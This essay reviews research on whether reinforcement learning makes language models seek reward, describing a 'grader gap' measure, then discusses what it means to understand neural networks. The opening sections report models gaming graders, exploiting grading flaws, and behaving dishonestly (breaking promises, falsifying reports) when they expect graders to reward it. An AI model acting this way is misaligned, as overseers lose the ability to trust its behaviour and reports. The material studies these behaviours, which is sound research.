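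According to the report, a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning partly predicted its frequency afterwards, but the frequency could change dramatically. Combining the starting frequency with the behaviour's advantage under the reward gave better predictions. This method works for behaviours that people can count in responses, but it doesn't show which objective, if any, produces them.

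It does suggest why the variety of training could matter. Suppose a model trains on 100 tasks, each with its own useful habit that appears in half the responses. Suppose also that a tendency to work out what the grader rewards appears in 1 per cent of responses to every task, and that all these behaviours have an Ā of 1. After one batch from each task, each habit has gained 0.5 units, and the general tendency has gained 100 × 0.01, or 1 unit, if its gains on different tasks add up. The two gains would be equal with 50 tasks, or with 500 if the tendency started at 0.1 per cent.

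*Physics of RL*, a forum post, reports a tradeoff of this kind in a toy model. More varied training could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even when it started out rarer, and the boundary beyond which it dominated was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 3 December 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

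Like seeking reward, a tendency to do what the user asked would be useful on nearly every task. The variety of tasks alone therefore gives no reason to expect a model to satisfy its grader rather than its user when the two conflict, so researchers have to measure what it does in those cases.

### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Sometimes this is obvious from the model's written reasoning. In one test, a version of a model from late in training was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. However, written reasoning is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on such a belief without mentioning it.

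The researchers therefore changed the belief and looked for a change in behaviour. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python), while another authority, such as the developer, preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

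grader gap = (share of comprehensions in the first copy) − (share in the second copy)

| What the models do | First copy | Second copy | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the grader | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Follow the developer | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Use more comprehensions because the documents mention them | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The percentages are illustrative, but the last row shows why two copies are necessary. With one copy, the model might use more comprehensions because it was pursuing the grader's approval, or just because the documents mentioned comprehensions.

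Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. On three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. The gaps stayed small and changed less when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users, the developer and an invented EU regulation, so the models had become more responsive to the grader specifically rather than to authority in general.

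They also tested honesty. In one scenario, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only with that tool. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Some copies had learned that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the opposite. This difference in training had little effect on an early version of o3 but a large effect on a late one. A model like the late version might do well on an honesty test because it expects honesty to be graded, and behave differently when it expects to be graded on something else.

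To check the measure, the researchers used models whose tendencies they knew more about. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. That version's average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

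These checks support the measure as a test of whose preferences a model follows. They don't show that the model has a mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which would require evidence of a search inside the network. The definition of reward-seeking covers a model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Many of these motivations could produce the same grader gap.

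Being aware of a grader is also different from trying to please it, since a model could notice the grader and still do what the user wanted. Højmark and colleagues mention that Anthropic's monitor of activations in Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

The o3 result may not hold for other training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and the two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the null result which difference was responsible. But vigji published the code, the documents and every output, so other researchers could test whether longer or more varied training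 would make Olmo side with its grader.

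## Judging claims that neural networks are or are not understood

OpenAI knows how it trained o3, but Højmark and colleagues had to run experiments to find out whether the model sides with its grader. Some people would conclude that nobody understands o3, while others would say that its developers must understand it because they built it. They could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree, because they often mean different things by "understand".

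Anthropic says that it understands the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron does simple arithmetic, but that "we don't understand why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

### Five senses of "understand"

Understanding a network can mean being able to write it down, reproduce it, predict its behaviour, explain why it gave one output rather than another, or change it on purpose. Whether a typical large language model is understood depends on which of these we mean, and on whether we are asking about its architecture, training algorithm, training problem or learned solution.

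| Sense | Architecture | Training problem | Training algorithm | Learned solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write it down | Yes. The code lists every operation. | Yes, though nobody could read all the data. | Yes. The code contains the update rule and settings. | The weights, yes. The method, only for some mechanisms. |
| Reproduce it | Yes, from the code. | Yes, with the same data, but human raters might choose differently a second time. | Yes. An exact repeat also needs the same random numbers. | Copying the weights works. Training again from a new start may produce another method. |
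| Predict behaviour from it | Some limits hold for any weights. | It suggests where errors will be common, as with rare tasks and birthdays. | It helps predict the final loss, but seldom the method. | Running the network gives the exact output. Shortcuts exist only for mechanisms that researchers have worked out. |
| Explain one output rather than another | Rarely, because the same operations can produce either. | It can explain why training favoured an answer. | It can explain why two training runs differ, mostly in small networks. | Yes, in cases that researchers have traced and tested. |
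| Change it on purpose | Easy to edit, but developers have to train again to see the full effect. | Same | Same | Anyone can change a weight. Getting a particular effect is much harder. |

Gyges's *Do we understand how neural networks work?* uses an example from Anthropic to show that researchers understand some things inside a language model. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude that was active when the model discussed the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at a high value, Claude brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense. The researchers could change what Claude talked about without knowing how it wrote the rest of each sentence.

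A computer can predict exactly what a model will write, given the weights, the input and the random numbers that select each token, but it does this by running the model, so nobody learns the answer any sooner. A prediction is more useful when it covers many inputs at once. For example, someone who knows the Pizza method can predict which sums the network will get wrong first when researchers delete one of its circles.

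Gyges describes treating language models like people as a rougher way to predict them. Users find that politeness tends to help and that an explanation may help a model that seems confused. This sometimes works, but psychologists don't understand people the way an engineer understands a refrigerator, so treating a model as a person can't give us that kind of understanding either. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

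How much understanding we need depends on what we want to do. People take medicines that trials have shown to work, even if nobody fully understands their molecular action. But a trial covers only the conditions its designers thought of. So a record of good behaviour under grading is not enough to show whether a model will behave well when it no longer predicts that its output will be graded.

### "We built them"

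Mysterianism is the view that people cannot understand the human mind. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel object to extending this attitude to engineered machines. They argue that we know the structure of neural networks because we designed and built them, and that we also know what they are for and which mapping from inputs to outputs we want them to approximate. They accept that we can't always predict or control neural networks, but say the same is true of all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", and experts understand those. In their view, "understanding" has no technical meaning in these debates, and people who talk about mystery use the word to sell AI.

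The claims about structure and purpose correctly describe the architecture and the training problem, and so does the claim about the mapping if it refers only to the training data. But the training data specify the mapping only for the inputs they contain, and a trained network also computes outputs for many other inputs. Like the agents trained with only red doors, two networks that fit their training data equally well can behave differently on new inputs.

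Failing to predict a system doesn't prove that we don't understand it. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, moves so erratically that nobody can forecast its position for long. Yet we know the equations of its motion, and we know from them that forecasts fail because a tiny difference in the starting position soon becomes a large one.

However, this reason doesn't carry over directly to a trained network, because we can store its starting state exactly and repeat its calculation as often as we like. We usually lack a shorter account of what the calculation does. Physicists were once in a similar position with gases. They knew how two particles collide long before statistical mechanics explained how the collisions of huge numbers of particles produce temperature and pressure. The new theory added to their understanding of gases without changing the laws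 of collision.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) disputes the premise that we built these systems: "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." This is a fair description of the weights, but people do build the architecture. The claims that networks are built and that they are grown don't conflict, because they are about different levels.

Even when people write every line of a program, they may not know what it does. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives the example of climate models, which scientists assemble from separate models of things such as the oceans, clouds and ice. To make the parts work together, programmers add local fixes that have no basis in the theory. After enough of these fixes, the program may no longer carry out the algorithm in its description. In another of Creel's examples, cosmologists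 ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. People who build a system therefore have good reason to expect that they can find out how it works, but they may not already know.

In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, Hill gives a different argument for the view that we understand networks. She was answering the computer scientist Matt Welsh, who had written that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Suppose we are puzzled that a network recognises dogs although none of its units seems to stand for a wet nose. Hill asks why any of them should. People may not know which features they use themselves, and might be responding to the tilt of the head rather than the nose. She concludes that deep learning is a "white box" full of arithmetic, and that it looks mysterious only when we try to force the results into familiar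 concepts.

This is a useful warning against expecting networks to share our concepts, but people can still discover unfamiliar methods. The network that adds modulo 113 does nothing like carrying digits, yet Nanda and colleagues described its method in terms of angles and waves. Networks sometimes use familiar parts too, such as the units for eyes and snouts that help one of them recognise dogs. Hill is right that we can see all the arithmetic, so we understand the network in the sense that we can write it down. Welsh's complaint seems to be about explaining what it does.

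Guest and colleagues suspect a commercial motive behind claims that neural networks are not understood. That motive is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are false, because a company can profit from saying that nobody understands its product even when that is true.

### Is it only the data that we don't understand?

Guest and colleagues do accept that the data a neural network stores in compressed form is unknown. They compare networks to databases, which also hold data without understanding the world. The writer Ted Chiang made a similar comparison in 2023, when he called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is an image file compressed by discarding some of the detail. On this view, a language model keeps an approximate copy of its training text, and understanding the model mainly requires understanding the text.

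A programmer who replied to the preprint objected that compressing data takes an algorithm, and that there are many to choose from. Chiang had made a similar point when he wrote that the best way to compress a long file of sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and replace the file with a calculator program.

Chess shows why the choice of algorithm matters. Imagine three programs that people have made from the same collection of games.

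| What the program keeps from the games | How it judges a position | How to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every position and who won | Looks it up | Make an odd move early, so that the position isn't in the collection |
| The average value of each piece | Counts 5 for a rook, 3 for a knight, 1 for a pawn | Give up pieces to set up a checkmate |
| The same values | Counts the pieces after every sequence of three moves | Prepare a threat that takes four |

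The second program compresses the games drastically. It treats a rook and a pawn as equal to two knights wherever they stand, even if one side is about to lose. The programs contain much the same information from the games, though some keep less of it, but they fail in different situations. An opponent would have to know the method as well as the data to exploit their weaknesses.

The modulo-113 network is a direct test of the stored-data view because Nanda and colleagues chose its training sums and could list all of them. They still had to discover how the network added. The network also went from memorising to adding by rotation while its training data stayed the same, so the data can't explain the change. Guest and colleagues could answer that "the data inside the model" includes how the network has encoded the data and uses them. But then their exception covers the whole learned solution,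 and they agree with the people they criticise about what is unknown.

The reply also has a weakness, because it counts any way of processing information as an algorithm, including looking up a stored answer. Every network runs an algorithm in this broad sense, so knowing that a network runs one tells us very little. The reply also relies on proofs that networks can in principle carry out any algorithm, but these only show that some setting of the weights could do so. If a network had only memorised a list, we could describe its method in a sentence, but we would have to study the list to learn nearly everything else about the network.

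The same model can rely on stored facts for one ability and on a procedure for another. When a language model gives someone's birthday correctly, it must have stored the date in some form, because no rule would produce it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line at the right place, it compares a count of characters with the width of the line, and comparing the model to a blurry JPEG doesn't help us understand how it does this. We have to investigate each ability to find out how much it depends on stored facts and how much on a procedure.

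### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue more pessimistically, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, that the code that produces a network is short and people understand it, but the learned solution may be too complicated to describe briefly. If so, that code may be the best thing to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Go has vastly more. If a game lasts up to 800 moves, with 100 reasonable options for each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, plausible games. People have long written books of advice on Go, but no short list of rules is enough to play it well. They argue that the useful rules have a heavy tail, meaning that however many we have written down, the remaining ones together would still greatly improve our play.

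They expect networks that deal with the everyday world to be even harder to compress, because that world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and in one famous song they are red. No principle lets us derive these facts from one another. Researchers who tried to shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard test that uses photographs, could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the smaller networks were unreadable.

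For arbitrary facts, we can calculate how short a description can be. If all 365 dates are equally likely, recording one birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A million birthdays therefore take about a megabyte, and no notation can reduce this on average. Any complete description of a model that could reproduce them all must be at least that long.

But a network that stores many facts can use a simple method to retrieve them, just as a long phone book needs only short instructions. If a model retrieved every birthday in the same way, we could explain how it does so without listing any dates. The balloon example shows that we can't briefly describe everything a network has learned, but we may still be able to briefly describe how it uses that information.

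Go raises a different problem for the argument, because its rules fit on a page. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play Go and chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, so the complexity of its weights did not come from a complicated world. Strictly speaking, the training code, the rules and the starting random numbers are even a short description of those weights, because a large enough computer could use them to produce the same weights again. A description that a person could follow and use seems to be missing. Whether one exists depends partly on what people can learn, so it is harder to prove that none does.

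Lillicrap and Kording propose a demanding test for such a description. It should let us write a powerful network without training it. By this standard, researchers understand the modulo-113 network fairly well, since simple formulas can replace most of its ReLU units. Nobody could write a network that plays Go or continues any given text without training it.

Findings since 2019 have weakened the argument in one respect. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody familiar with the methods of the time would say they gave a good understanding of models like AlphaGo or GPT-2. This is still true of whole models, but researchers have explained some individual mechanisms in much larger ones, such as how Claude Haiku breaks lines. They have also found activations in AlphaZero that correspond to chess ideas such as the value of pieces, and people have learned new chess tactics from AlphaZero. Most of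 these successes are more like understanding tic-tac-toe than understanding Go, because each concerns a quantity or rule that someone can state. They don't show that the rest of a model will divide into similar pieces, or that a person could remember all the pieces if it did.

Gyges predicts that systems will get harder to explain as they improve. If training removed everything redundant from a network, the only correct explanation of it would be the network itself. This is possible, but current networks are far from that limit. Even the modulo-113 network is far larger than a description of its method.

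Another hope is that networks will turn out to be like gases, which we can describe by temperature and pressure without tracking every atom. The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* takes this view, arguing that individual weights and activations are too fine a description for most purposes. Lillicrap and Kording had already objected to the same analogy for brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry the effects of experience since birth. The objection seems to apply to trained weights too, because swapping two weights, unlike swapping two molecules of the same gas, may change the network's answer to a particular question. Summary quantities can still work well for questions about averages, as they do in the theory of training, without explaining how a model answers that particular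 question.

We also probably don't understand the recipe as well as its length suggests. *The Opacity of Descent* argues that researchers design architectures and losses with some idea of what they should do, but can't tell what kind of solution gradient descent will find until they examine the result. Someone who knows the recipe can write it down, repeat it and make useful variations. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to build a better network, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust one that has already been trained.

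### Kinds of opacity

Philosophers of science have drawn finer distinctions, which partly match the four levels. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and having one doesn't guarantee having another. *Functional transparency* means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural transparency* means knowing how the code carries it out. *Run transparency* means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

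Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the one that learning produces. For neural networks, functional transparency therefore has to be judged separately for each. We may know the learning algorithm completely and still lack functional transparency about the learned one.

Philosophers of science also distinguish how a network learns from what it has learned to rely on in the data. Particle physicists have investigated what networks rely on without examining any weights. In 2018, Chang and colleagues trained networks to recognise simulated collisions that produced a new particle. They then removed the information about the particle's mass from the data and trained again. For one kind of particle, the networks could no longer do the task, so they must have depended on the mass. For another kind, they still did better than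 chance until the physicists also removed information about the directions in which the collision's products flew off.

| Question | Closest level | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Which algorithm trains the network? | Training algorithm | It matches well. |
| Which algorithm has the network learned? | Learned solution | It matches well. |
| How does the code carry out the algorithm? | Architecture | The code leaves the weights blank, so for a trained network the answer also involves the learned solution. |
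| What happened on this run? | None | It covers hardware faults and the particular input. |
| How does learning proceed? | Training algorithm | The answer also depends on the architecture and the data. |
| What in the data does the network rely on? | Learned solution | The answer names the information but not the calculation. |

The fourth row includes things that the four levels leave out, such as hardware faults. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt their data. Similarly, a faulty chip could make a language model produce nonsense even if its architecture, training and weights were fine. A complete explanation of one output has to rule out such faults, though for most questions about how a model works we can assume that the hardware worked correctly.

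The last row shows that an explanation can be useful without describing the method. Creel discusses LIME, a program that explains single decisions by other programs. A medical network might diagnose flu from thousands of small factors. LIME makes slight changes to the patient's record, measures how the diagnosis changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights can then show the doctor that the most important factors were sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue.

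Suppose a network computes x² and we want to explain its output at x = 3. The formula 6x − 9 is very accurate near that point. At x = 3.1 it gives 9.6, and the network gives 9.61. But the network never computes 6x − 9, and at x = 10 the formula gives 51 instead of 100. Similarly, LIME's list is a good guide to which small changes would alter this patient's diagnosis, but it isn't the procedure that produced the diagnosis, and it may be wrong about a very different patient.

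Looking for what a network relies on can also reveal a problem in the training data. Google researchers generated pictures that an image-recognition network would most strongly label as dumbbells. The pictures included arms holding the weights, probably because the network had rarely or never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The finding was about the learned solution, but the obvious remedy was to change the training problem by adding photographs of dumbbells on their own.

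### What does not follow

Not knowing how a system works is no evidence that it has experiences. For a while nobody knew how small networks added numbers modulo 113, and that gave no reason to think those networks had experiences. Some people argue that language models might be conscious because nobody knows how they work. This is reasonable if "might" means only that we haven't ruled it out.

According to some theories, whether a system is conscious depends on how it processes information, so we would need to know more about a network's learned solution to apply them. That knowledge would make little difference on theories that require a living body. On either kind of theory, our ignorance of the learned solution is not evidence that the network is conscious.

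Whether we understand a network and whether the network understands the world are independent questions, though they are easy to confuse. Guest and colleagues deny that networks understand anything, while many people who say that nobody understands language models also think that the models understand a lot. We understand pocket calculators completely, but few people think that calculators understand numbers. Conversely, people understood each other's speech for thousands of years before anyone knew what a nerve cell was.

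Knowing the designed levels of a network is not enough to establish what it can do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls attempts to settle what a model can do by describing it as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication the "Re-description Fallacy". Such a description may be accurate, but whether a model reasons or uses grammar depends on what causes its behaviour, and finding that out requires changing parts of the mechanism and observing the effects. Gyges is happy to call language models "glorified autocomplete" and "just a bundle of statistics", but adds that we learn almost nothing about any given river from knowing that rivers are just water.

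The same mistake underlies the argument that a network can do nothing new because people wrote its code and chose its data. The modulo-113 network correctly answered sums it had never seen, using trigonometry that its designers hadn't put in their code. This novelty is modest, since the answers were already known and the trigonometry is centuries old, but it refutes the general claim that a network can only return what its designers put in. Finding out how far a particular model can go beyond its training data requires testing that model on problems whose solutions it could not have seen.
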